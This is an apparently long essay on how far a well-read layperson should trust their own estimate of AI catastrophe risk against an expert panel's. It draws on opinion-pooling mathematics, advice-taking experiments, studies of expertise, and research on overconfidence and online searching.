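| Reader's error (s) | Panel's error (e) | Correlation (r) | Weight on the reader's 40% | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
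| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 29% |

In the last row, the reader is twice as accurate as the panel and still ends up at 29%. So a reader who stays at 40% after hearing the panel is assuming either that their own judgement is very accurate or that the panel's is very inaccurate.

Unrelated errors of 2 and 1 would typically put the two estimates about 2.2 apart. The actual gap of 2.54 is about what one would expect from these figures, but many other figures would also be consistent with it.

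Including the reader's judgement also improves accuracy less than the move from 5% to 8% suggests. It reduces the typical error from 1 for the panel alone to 0.89, or only to 0.97 if the correlation is 0.25.

A reader can easily lose that improvement by being a little vain. Because the error curve is symmetrical, a reader who gives their own judgement more than twice the best weight does worse than one who adopts the panel's number. Bednarik and Schultze work through a case in which someone overrates their accuracy relative to an adviser's by a factor of three. If the example reader made that mistake, they would give themselves a weight of 43% instead of 20% and reach an estimate of about 14%, with a typical error slightly larger than the panel's.

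Calculated weights have a poor record even among professionals. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) reports that simple averages have often worked better in practice than the theoretically best combination. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights, and their mistakes add more error than the weighting removes. This is a good reason to count the members of a panel equally, but it doesn't justify the reader going halfway towards the panel. If the reader's typical error is 2 and the panel's is 1, the halfway point has a typical error of 1.12, which is worse than the panel's.

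### Why a thousand experts can be worth four

A typical error of 1 may seem large for a panel of, say, 1,000 experts. If each expert had a typical error of 2 and their errors were unrelated, averaging would cut the panel's error to about 0.06. The reader's own judgement should then get a weight of about 0.1%.

But experts share mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.25. Each expert's average squared error is 4 (two squared), of which 1 comes from mistakes they all share and 3 from mistakes of their own. Averaging 1,000 answers divides the 3 by 1,000 but leaves the 1 unchanged. The panel's average squared error is therefore 1.003, and its typical error is almost exactly 1. Four experts with unrelated mistakes would do about as well, since 4 divided by 4 is also 1.

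Most of the benefit of adding experts comes from the first few. With the same correlation, ten experts are worth about three independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.9, and a million are worth only four. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that a group of dependent experts is worth no more than the same number of independent ones.

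The reader's 20% weight also follows from these results. A reader with a typical error of 2, whose mistakes are unrelated to the experts', counts as a fifth independent expert. This is generous to someone with 100 hours of reading, because it assumes they are as accurate as a member of the panel.

AI researchers share some mistakes, as their 2023 forecasts about mathematics showed. But a survey can't show how large the shared error is, because a shared error moves every answer the same way. The spread of the answers reflects only the mistakes that differ from person to person. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between sources. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the thousand experts would be worth only two independent ones, and an independent reader's weight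 would rise to a third.

People are not good at noticing when opinions depend on each other. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people undervalue independent opinions that seem to conflict, yet put some trust in agreement that may arise only because the opinions are dependent. Five authors who learned the case for AI risk from the same essay will agree with each other, and a reader may well count their agreement as five separate confirmations.

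### What someone who learned from the experts can add

A reader whose whole view comes from the panel's own writings has absorbed the experts' shared mistakes and added some misunderstandings of their own. The reader's estimate has the panel's average squared error of 1, plus another 3 from the misunderstandings, which makes 4 in total and a typical error of 2. The correlation between the reader's error and the panel's is exactly 0.5, the point at which the reader's weight reaches zero. Any weight above zero would add some of the reader's misunderstandings to the panel's estimate without correcting any of the panel's mistakes.

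If a reader's mistakes overlap with each expert's as much as the experts' overlap with one another, the formula gives the reader a weight of one in 1,001, even if the reader thought hard about what they read and didn't just copy it. Lewis recommends the same weight. He is right about a reader who resembles the experts, so anyone arguing for a larger weight has to show how the reader differs from them.

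The reader from the DNA company differs from the panel in this way, since their knowledge of how firms check customers comes from outside it. An outsider might also avoid a mistake that experts make because of their profession. For example, people who build AI systems may too readily assume that engineers will fix whatever goes wrong. A reader without that habit makes errors that are less correlated with the panel's, even if they know much less about AI.

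Many readers will seem independent of a panel of AI researchers because they got their views from AI safety researchers. Their 40% estimate adds something the panel may lack, but what it adds is the safety researchers' judgement at second hand. It would be more accurate to put the safety researchers' own estimates into the calculation. Once those are included, the reader's estimate is again a less accurate version of estimates already counted.

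If the correlation is above 0.5, the weight on the reader's estimate becomes negative. At 0.75 it is −0.25, and the combined estimate is 2.7%, below both the reader's estimate and the panel's. A reader with that correlation tends to make the same mistake as the panel, but a larger one, so a very high estimate from the reader suggests that the panel's is somewhat too high as well. This reasoning is sound, but it would not be sensible to act on it when the correlation is a guess.

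### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If AI researchers consistently underestimate the danger, perhaps because people who fear AI avoid the job, no choice of weight will remove that bias.

Suppose their bias is 1 on the log-odds scale, so that their odds are too low by a factor of 2.7. Someone who knew this would first correct the 5% to about 13%. Combining that with the reader's 40%, still at a weight of 20%, gives 16%, twice the earlier answer. A bias of the same size in the reader changes the result much less. If the reader has read more alarming books than reassuring ones and should be at 20%, the combined estimate falls only from 8% to 6.7%.

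The reader and the panel may also share a bias, for instance if both assume that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Any weight between 0 and 1 then leaves the full shared bias in the answer. Reading more of the same books doesn't reduce it, and agreement between the reader and the panel would make the answer look more reliable without reducing the bias.

Correcting for bias therefore matters more than fine-tuning the weight, but it is also much easier to abuse. The reader can get back to 40%, or any other number, by assuming a large enough bias in the panel. A correction deserves some trust if it rests on evidence that people on the other side would also accept, such as a record of past forecasts that were too low.

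### Why averaging the percentages gives 12%

Applying the same weights directly to the percentages gives a fifth of 40 plus four-fifths of 5, or 12%. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool, and they call the log-odds method a logarithmic one. In a linear pool, the higher number dominates. If the panel had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear pool would still give about 8%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 8% to 0.4%. The linear pool largely loses the difference between the two panel estimates, even though 0.1% is a much stronger claim than 5%.

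*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives a weighted logarithmic pool and shows that it has the external Bayesian property, which means that new evidence has the same effect whether people respond to it before or after combining their opinions. Suppose a new AI system does something alarming, and everyone agrees that this doubles the odds of catastrophe. In the logarithmic pool, 8% becomes 15% either way. In the linear pool, the reader gets 21% by combining first and 19% by combining afterwards, even though the order seems irrelevant to the risk.

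The linear pool is right for a different situation. If the reader thought there was a 20% chance that their own figure was exactly right and an 80% chance that the panel's was, 12% would be correct. But that is a strange thing to believe about two rough estimates. It is more natural to treat both as blurred readings of a single answer, and then 8% is the better figure. (The answer could easily lie anywhere from about 3.5% to 18%. That range stretches further above 8% than below it, so someone who wants its average and not its middle would say roughly 10%.)

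Plain averaging is still useful. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, report that the average of several people's probabilities is generally better than the individual probabilities. The choice between the two pools makes little difference when the estimates are close together or both near 50%, but it matters a great deal for small probabilities that differ by a factor of eight.

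### How people weigh advice in experiments

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people actually give advice and a fourth on how much they would pay for it. People gave the advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv later wrote that they could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. They also quickly formed a view of an adviser, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

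Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives detailed figures from a similar design. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and that of another student picked at random, and could revise their estimate. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so weighting the two answers about equally would have been sensible.

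On average the students gave the advice a weight of 27%, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half. By comparing the answers with the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 44%. Even so, the advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it 17 percentage points more weight would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance.

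For two equals, then, hearing a second opinion matters more than weighting it precisely. The weight matters more when one side is much more accurate. If the example reader weighted the panel's estimate as these students weighted each other's, they would give their own estimate 73% of the weight and end up at 25%. Their typical error would be about 1.5, which is about 50% larger than the panel's.

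The students who knew more history gave less weight to advice, which was reasonable. In a second study, with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 33% to advice close to their own answer and only 17% to advice far from it. The less informed half showed no clear pattern of this kind. A well-read person may likewise give less weight to an estimate an eighth the size of their own, although such an estimate could change their view the most.

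In Yaniv's third study, a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each person's own answer or subtracting the same number from it. Half of this advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. People still moved their answers towards the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Advice made from someone's own estimate adds no information about history, much as the blurred copy of the panel adds nothing to the panel.

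According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that averaging two people's estimates is better in most situations, but choosing one is better if one person is much more accurate and it is easy to see who. If their errors are unrelated and it is certain who is more accurate, choosing is better once one person's average squared error is more than three times the other's. The example reader's error is four times the panel's by this measure, so if the reader could only average or choose, they should choose the panel's 5%.

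In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, people chose one of two estimates about half the time, averaged them in only about 20% of cases, and weighted them unequally in the rest. Choosing is risky because a person who picks the worse estimate gets no benefit from the better one.

People handle disagreements between others more sensibly than their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment in which participants averaged two strangers' estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other person's. They had received identical feedback on past accuracy in both cases. Lewis asks people to be as detached about their own estimates as they are about strangers'.

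*Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people who saw two, four or eight opinions still heavily discounted the ones far from their own. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), the total weight people gave to others' opinions barely changed with the number of opinions. On AI risk, someone whose own estimate is 40% would then listen mainly to experts who already say something similar.

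### From historical dates to human extinction

Yaniv could calculate the best weight because the quiz questions, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, had known answers. Nobody can do that for existential risk, so the experiments can't determine how much weight readers should give their own judgement. The 44% figure has no special status outside Yaniv's quiz, where the advice came from fellow students. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, points out that if the advisers are experts, even an equal split gives their opinions too little weight.

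*Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, objects that most of the experiments give participants only a number as advice, whereas real advisers, like the experts who write about AI, usually give reasons. Yaniv explains the discounting by the fact that people can see the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. If that were the full explanation, the discounting should mostly disappear for someone who has read the experts' arguments. But participants in the Durham studies strongly preferred advice with reasons and still discounted it as much as bare numbers. They read only a few lines of reasoning, far less than someone who spends 100 hours on the literature, so this is only modest evidence that readers of long arguments behave the same way.

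Some discounting of advice may be sensible in ordinary life. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring to the laboratory habits from a world in which trusting too easily can be very harmful. Yaniv's student advisers had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Some experts on AI work for companies that sell it, and others for organisations that raise money by warning about it, so a reader has more reason to be careful with them than with Yaniv's advisers. Suspicion of one camp is a reason to look for experts with less to gain, but it doesn't make the reader's own estimate more accurate.

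In the experiments, people favoured their own opinions even when they could earn cash bonuses for accuracy and their advisers were just as good as they were. This tendency seems unlikely to vanish when there is no bonus or feedback. If 20% feels like an insultingly low weight for 100 hours of work, that is largely what the experiments would predict, and the feeling is not evidence that the weight is wrong.

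## What reading can and cannot teach

A hundred hours of reading should count only if it makes the reader's judgement more accurate or gives the reader something the experts lack. Sociologists of science have concluded that how much people can learn about a science without doing it depends heavily on whether they only read or also talk to scientists.

### From beer mats to research

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University divided specialist knowledge into five levels. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, which Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes as what people need for a pub quiz. Someone with this knowledge of chess may know that a bishop moves diagonally and still be unable to play. The next level is popular understanding, which people get from magazines and general books. It includes a grasp of what the ideas mean, but *Evans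 and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the book, adds that popular understanding is only suitable for settled science. Above that is primary source knowledge, which comes from reading the field's own papers.

The top two levels require contact with people in the field. Someone with *interactional expertise* can speak a field's language fluently and make sound technical judgements about it without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans give high-level journalists and sports coaches who never played the sport as examples. Someone with *contributory expertise* can also do the work.

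After books, papers and long arguments, the example reader probably has primary source knowledge of some parts of AI risk and a popular understanding of the rest. Hardly any of what they have learned is settled science.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins, a sociologist, tested the idea of interactional expertise on himself. Since 1972 he had studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, and for about ten years he went to most of their conferences. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes an imitation game, a version of the Turing test with people in place of computers. A physicist in the field sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, with mathematical questions banned. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven could not tell, and two picked the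 wrong person.

In a later test marked by physicists, Collins scored nearly as well as a panel of gravitational-wave physicists and clearly better than physicists from other fields.

His group also played the game with blind people. The group expected blind people to be good at passing as sighted, because they spend their lives talking with sighted people, and sighted people to be bad at passing as blind. Blind people succeeded 86% of the time and sighted people 13%, though the samples were small.

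Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that the original analysis treated several results from the same person as independent. They ran a new version in which 221 judges read descriptions of crossing a street and decided which were genuine. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94 at telling blind people from sighted pretenders, and ordinary sighted judges scored 0.44. Sighted specialists who had spent an average of 13 years teaching blind people to get around scored 0.68, but their lead over the other sighted judges could have been due to chance. Sighted judges also did better than guessing at spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted, which the theory had not predicted. Immersion seems to teach people something, but more slowly and less completely than Collins's success suggests.

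An argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO project, shows what Collins had learned. Barish was about to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of an unhappy LIGO scientist, told him that the team did not yet know enough about unwanted noise. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the required level, so the big detectors needed only their extra length. Collins and Evans (2015) reprint the transcript in *Expertise Revisited I*. Collins stops at this point and invites readers who think they understand the physics as well as he does to work out what he should say next.

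He asked whether the prototype had used the same arrangement of mirrors and light that the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could add noise, though he thought hard work would remove it. Most people who had followed the argument up to Barish's answer would not have thought to ask that. Similarly, a person can understand every step of the case for or against AI risk and have no idea how its best critics would reply.

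Collins was fluent in the field but still not well placed to overrule it. He later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, disagreed with the physicists, and got into another heated argument. Collins and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

### Papers that the field ignores

In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper linking his early claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays from space. Other physicists in the field ignored it. An outsider reading the journals could not have known this, because the paper looked like any other. According to Collins and Evans, a field always has "more publications than credible publications", and people learn which ones are credible by talking to its members.

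The mistake can do great harm. Cardiff University's *Publications* summarises Martin Weinel's study of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT. Mbeki then barred public hospitals from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Mainstream scientists accepted that the drug worked, and only a few mavericks thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Weinel classes Mbeki's knowledge as primary source knowledge and links the decision to tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

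A chatbot may not solve this problem, because its answers can change with the papers it is told to trust, even though mainstream science dominates the text it learned from. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a customised version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. One question was whether the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, has an exact formula. The ordinary version answered that no valid formula exists, and two experts gave it 7 and 8 out of 10. The customised version offered several formulas, and both experts gave it zero.

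Collins and colleagues think the altered answers would convince non-specialists, which is plausible, but they did not test this. The ordinary chatbot's good marks are also evidence against a strict reading of Collins's view, because they suggest that someone with no contact with physicists can now find out what most physicists think. On AI risk, though, there is much less of a mainstream view for a chatbot to repeat.

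The main weakness of Collins's account as a guide to whom to believe is that it defines experts by membership. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins 2018) defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised, whether or not the group is right, so astrologers are experts in astrology. Goldman's definition, by contrast, requires an expert to have more true beliefs than most people. On Collins's account, contact with a field teaches people what its members take seriously, and the members may be mistaken. Specialists in Weber's field were almost certainly right to ignore his paper. But before 2015 hardly any academics worked on alignment, and anyone who had learned from AI researchers what was worth reading would have skipped most of the early writing on it.

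Contact with experts can also make a person's mistakes more like theirs. A reader with a typical error of 2, unrelated to the panel's error of 1, had a weight of 20%. If a year among AI researchers cuts the reader's error to 1.5 but raises its correlation with the panel's error to 0.5, the weight drops to about 14%. The reader's judgement has improved, but it adds less to the panel's because the two now tend to be wrong in the same direction.

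Another objection, from a review in American Scientist, is that Collins and Evans's scheme works when one specialty is clearly the relevant one, but less well when several compete over a problem. Several specialties compete over AI risk. Someone who spent a year with machine learning researchers would learn to ignore some papers that they would have learned to admire in a year with safety researchers. Collins and Evans are right that papers alone can mislead, but a reader would need contact with more than one group to correct for this on AI risk.

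Some philosophers want a broader idea of interactional expertise. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, a page by a research group at the University of Waterloo, suggests that the concept could legitimise relevant knowledge held by people who aren't now counted as experts. Collins and Evans reply that such people usually contribute practical expertise of their own rather than fluency in the scientists' language. The reader from the DNA company fits that description and can know something useful without talking like an AI researcher.

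### What makes an inquiry competent

In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) set two requirements for competent inquiry. The person's methods of finding and judging evidence must lead to the right answer often enough, and the person must not be in a position to recognise that the inquiry is irresponsible.

Their example is someone who sees drops on a window and concludes that it is raining. If a neighbour's sprinkler often wets the window, this method fails the first condition, even if the person doesn't know about the sprinkler. If the person does know and still doesn't step outside to check, the inquiry fails the second condition as well, even if it happens to be raining.

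Nobody can show that the example reader meets the first condition, because nobody knows how often this kind of reading leads to the right probability of an existential catastrophe. Experts have the same problem. The second condition is easier to check. A reader who knows that they found every book through one worried friend's recommendations is like the person who knows about the sprinkler. The doctoral student whose estimate followed whatever they had just read is in a similar position, except that the student noticed and said so.

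Competence usually requires what Ballantyne and colleagues call *scaffolding*, meaning the training, tools and social support that turn a beginner into a capable researcher. They compare doing research entirely on one's own to driving on one's own highway, since somebody else always had to build the road. A young scientist attends courses, gets corrected homework back, asks questions, and spends long hours in a laboratory with people who notice mistakes. Someone who reads alone usually lacks these corrections. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, similarly argues that intellectual autonomy consists mostly in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say.

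Without corrections, more work can make an error worse. For centuries people have tried to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In the nineteenth century Pierre Wantzel proved that no method can do this for every angle. These tools can construct only lengths obtained from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting a 60-degree angle requires a length that solves a cubic equation and can't be obtained this way.

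Amateurs have nevertheless spent decades working on their own solutions and trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong. Another year of drawing doesn't help them, because it produces a more elaborate construction whose mistake is harder to find, and leaves them with more work to defend. They need some algebra, but they can't discover that by drawing.

A reader who spends a second hundred hours on the same kind of book about AI could be making the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can prove an estimate of 40% wrong, as mathematicians can with the trisectors' claims. In one way this leaves the reader worse off, since an error in the estimate could last indefinitely without anyone being able to identify it.

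Ballantyne and colleagues list small samples, a preference for confirming evidence, and like-minded colleagues among the known problems of social science, and conclude that lay and expert research differ in degree, not in kind. People who estimate existential risk for a living have plenty of colleagues who can correct their reasoning, but they have no outcomes to check their probabilities against. They are therefore not much better equipped than the reader to correct errors in those probabilities.

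### Experts outside their own subject

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted vitamin C for health benefits that medical experts denied. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, call this *epistemic trespassing*, or passing judgement in a field where one lacks the necessary skills or evidence. They think it is a particular danger when a question needs evidence from several fields. Skills carry over less well the further someone moves from the subject in which they learned them, which weakens the common defence that critical thinking works anywhere.

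AI researchers who give a single probability of catastrophe are judging partly outside their field, because the estimate depends on whether society would stop the damage in time, which is a political question. An economist who is confident that AI systems will stay controllable is also judging outside their field, because that question is technical.

This is a good reason to give the panel's view of the political step less weight than its view of the technical ones. It isn't a reason to give the reader's view more weight, because the reader is judging outside their expertise on every step. Ballantyne and Dunning advise people in that position either to learn the other field or to avoid confident answers, and someone with an estimate of 40% could do either.

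The best evidence on how much specialist knowledge helps in judging politics comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They were hardly more accurate about the regions they specialised in than about regions they knew only as well-informed readers of the news. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts did on either kind of question. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts.

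In political forecasting, then, early study seems to help a good deal and further years of it very little. This is somewhat encouraging for someone with 100 hours of reading. But Tetlock's non-specialists were professionals working outside their own area, most of them with long academic training, and the example reader may be closer to the undergraduates. The specialists also weren't very good at forecasting, so matching them is a modest achievement. And the questions were about the next few years, a period short enough for forecasters to get some feedback.

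If the reader is as accurate as a political specialist, their view of how governments would respond to AI deserves about as much weight as one specialist's, but less than the average of fifty specialists' views. Tetlock's result also applies only to the accuracy of specialists' forecasts, not to what they know. An expert on Russia who forecasts no better than a newspaper reader can still explain how the Russian army makes decisions, and may well know of an obstacle the newspaper reader has never heard of.

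### What a hundred hours can settle

The number of hours someone has spent on a subject is a poor measure of their judgement, because what they learn depends on how they use the time and who corrects them. Ten hours on a tenth book with the same argument may add nothing, whereas a researcher could explain within an hour that nobody takes a certain paper seriously any more, which could save the reader from basing an estimate on it. Learning to check sources may also be worth more than another book, since Ballantyne and colleagues report that training programmes reliably make students better at it.

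It also matters which part of the question the hours go into. Reading is enough to settle some parts of a disagreement about AI risk, but it can mislead on others:

| Part of the question | What reading can teach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two estimates are about the same event and period | Nearly everything | Cases where the people themselves were vague |
| Whether a conclusion follows from its steps | Whether the reasoning holds together | Routes to catastrophe that nobody has written about |
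| How governments respond to new dangers | The record on nuclear weapons, epidemics and accidents | Whether AI would be similar |
| Whether current safety methods work | Published results and their stated limits | How easily the results break when someone changes the set-up |
| How hard it is to make a dangerous virus | The main steps | How often skilled people fail at them |

The last two rows depend on hands-on work. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The only scientists who succeeded had significant social contact with someone who had already built one. One of them, Bob Harrison, then had enormous difficulty making a second laser, even though he had a working one across the room. In another case described by Cardiff University, Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, partly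 because the published reports left out things the Russians knew how to do.

Scientists sometimes leave a detail out of a paper because they don't realise it matters. This supports Eric Xing's warning that making a virus is much harder than the instructions suggest. It is weaker evidence about what an advanced AI could help people do, because an AI that watched the work and corrected mistakes might supply some of what the papers omit. A reader can understand both points, but only people with laboratory experience can judge how much they matter.

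The example reader therefore has a reason to separate the beliefs behind the 40% before defending it. If most of the gap with the panel comes from a view about how governments behave, the reading may have been good preparation. If it comes from a belief that present safety methods will fail on more capable systems, the reader is relying on other people's experiments and should probably move a long way towards the views of those who run them.

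### Evidence that outsiders cannot read

Some of the most relevant evidence is unpublished. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These employees have seen how the models behave in tests, and further study would not give a reader that experience.

Knowing that hidden evidence exists should make a reader less certain of their estimate, but it is no reason to raise or lower the estimate, since unpublished results could be reassuring or alarming. The Axios report does give some reason to raise it, because the employees who have seen the evidence are worried. But the report gives their conclusion without most of their reasons, so it should affect the reader's all-things-considered credence and hardly change their independent impression. The report also can't show how typical these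 employees are, and Axios found them divided about whether developers can fix the problem or should stop training.

Suppose the reader decides that such a report is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. That doubles the odds, which would raise an earlier estimate of 40% to 57%. The same reasoning would raise the panel's 5% to nearly 10%. The report is a reason to raise both estimates, but it gives the reader no new reason to trust their own judgement over the panel's.

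Most academic AI researchers, like the reader, have no access to unreleased models, which narrows the panel's advantage in this one respect. The researchers behind the 5% also answered in 2023, before any of these models existed, so anyone who defers to that figure today has to guess what they would say now.

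## Why reading can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Reading about a subject usually makes people more confident in their opinions about it. But in several experiments, confidence rose much faster than accuracy, especially among people who had just started learning. If the example reader feels much more confident in the 40% estimate after 100 hours of reading than after ten, that feeling alone is poor evidence that the estimate has become more accurate.

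### Beginners who learn a little

The psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning report six studies of beginners' confidence in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four of them, people learned a task by trial and error, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. The diseases were fictitious, so nobody had any experience of them. The symptoms were imperfect guides, so even an ideal diagnostician would sometimes have been wrong. Participants found out after every case whether they were right, according to Dunning's account in HotAir's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

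Participants in Sanchez and Dunning's study started cautiously. After a handful of correct diagnoses, their confidence rose far above their accuracy, a pattern the researchers call a "beginner's bubble". The bubble came from theories that people formed after only a few cases. Someone who sees three feverish patients turn out to be sick may decide that fever identifies the disease and feel that they know how to diagnose it. Later cases contradicted many of these theories. Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, before starting to rise again.

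The other two studies found a similar pattern when they compared what people of different ages knew about money with what they thought they knew. Self-ratings rose quickly among young adults and then stayed level until late adulthood, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. This evidence is weaker because generations differ in ways other than age.

Ballantyne and colleagues use two coins to explain why early theories feel convincing. One coin lands heads five times out of five, and the other gives three heads and two tails. Most people feel ready to judge whether the first coin is fair but not the second, although five tosses are too few for either. A fair coin lands the same way up five times in a row about once in 16 attempts. Similarly, someone whose first five articles on AI risk all agree may feel they have seen enough. Articles are a worse sample than coin tosses,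 because people often find the second article through a link in the first.

The beginner's bubble of overconfidence stopped growing because people kept finding out that they were wrong about the imaginary patients. Someone who reads about existential risk gets no such corrections, but they also don't get the early successes that helped the bubble grow.

In a more recent experiment, people learned from a written sheet instead of from practice, which is closer to reading. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 American undergraduates to diagnose illnesses such as measles and meningitis. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, and after each stage they chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. One group relied on everyday knowledge, another studied a list of illnesses and their symptoms for five minutes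 beforehand, and a third could consult the list throughout.

In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed new patients and could choose after each instalment whether to see more symptoms. In the table, overconfidence is the students' average confidence minus the percentage of diagnoses they got right.

| Group | Overconfidence at the end of a case, first experiment | Overconfidence at the end of a case, second experiment | Asked for more after the first symptoms |
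|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 23 points | 18 points | 60% |
| Five minutes with the list | 37 points | 33 points | 42% |
| List available throughout | 3 points | 12 points | 60% |

The five-minute group was the most overconfident in both experiments, but for slightly different reasons. Across the whole first experiment, it was 16 points more overconfident than the group with no list. About 7 of those points came from greater confidence and 9 from lower accuracy. In the second experiment, the five-minute group was 12 points more overconfident, mostly because of greater confidence, since the groups were about equally accurate.

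As the last column shows, the students who had studied briefly were the least likely to ask for more information, even though it was free. This result may matter most for the example reader.

The third group had the list in front of it, so Hong and colleagues compared brief study with having a reference to hand, and didn't test the effect of long study. The example reader has studied for far more than five minutes, but someone who read a persuasive book last year and now remembers mainly its conclusion is in some ways closer to the second group than to the third. Going back to the book to check what it argued might help more than reading another.

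Longer exposure doesn't reliably cure the problem. Hong and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians more and more information about a single patient. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, while their accuracy improved only modestly. (Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern as their students saw more symptoms, and found no statistically clear rise in overconfidence.)

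Information can raise people's confidence even when it isn't useful. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people who watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves.

### Looking things up

Searching online to check a false claim can make people more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged news articles within 48 hours of publication, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of participants to search online before answering. This group was 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as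 true, a relative increase of 19%.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when other people searched for the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond.

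In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google results. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. People influence their results through the words they type, so this difference may not be due to the sites alone. For example, one false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" did.

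Someone who checks an argument about AI may easily make the same mistake. A search for "instrumental convergence" will probably lead mostly to writers who take the idea seriously, because few others use the term, while one for "AI doomers" will probably lead mostly to writers who think the doomers are wrong. In both cases the reader may feel that several independent sources have confirmed what they read.

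Searching also increased belief in true articles, so it is not simply harmful. In the first experiment, belief rose by 7.2 points for true articles and 5.7 for false ones, making searchers more trusting in general but hardly better at telling the two apart. In the second, it rose by about 2 points for true articles and 7 for false ones, so searching was clearly worse than not searching.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result from an experiment with 104 people, in which participants found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. So looking things up can help, and Aslett's fifth experiment suggests that whether it does depends largely on what the search returns.

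### Confident opponents of a consensus

The people who are surest that the experts are wrong may know less than average. *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies that compared people's opposition to the scientific consensus with how much they thought they knew and how much they actually knew. The studies covered seven issues, including vaccination and nuclear power, as well as COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as masks. The strongest opponents rated their own knowledge highest and scored lowest on factual tests.

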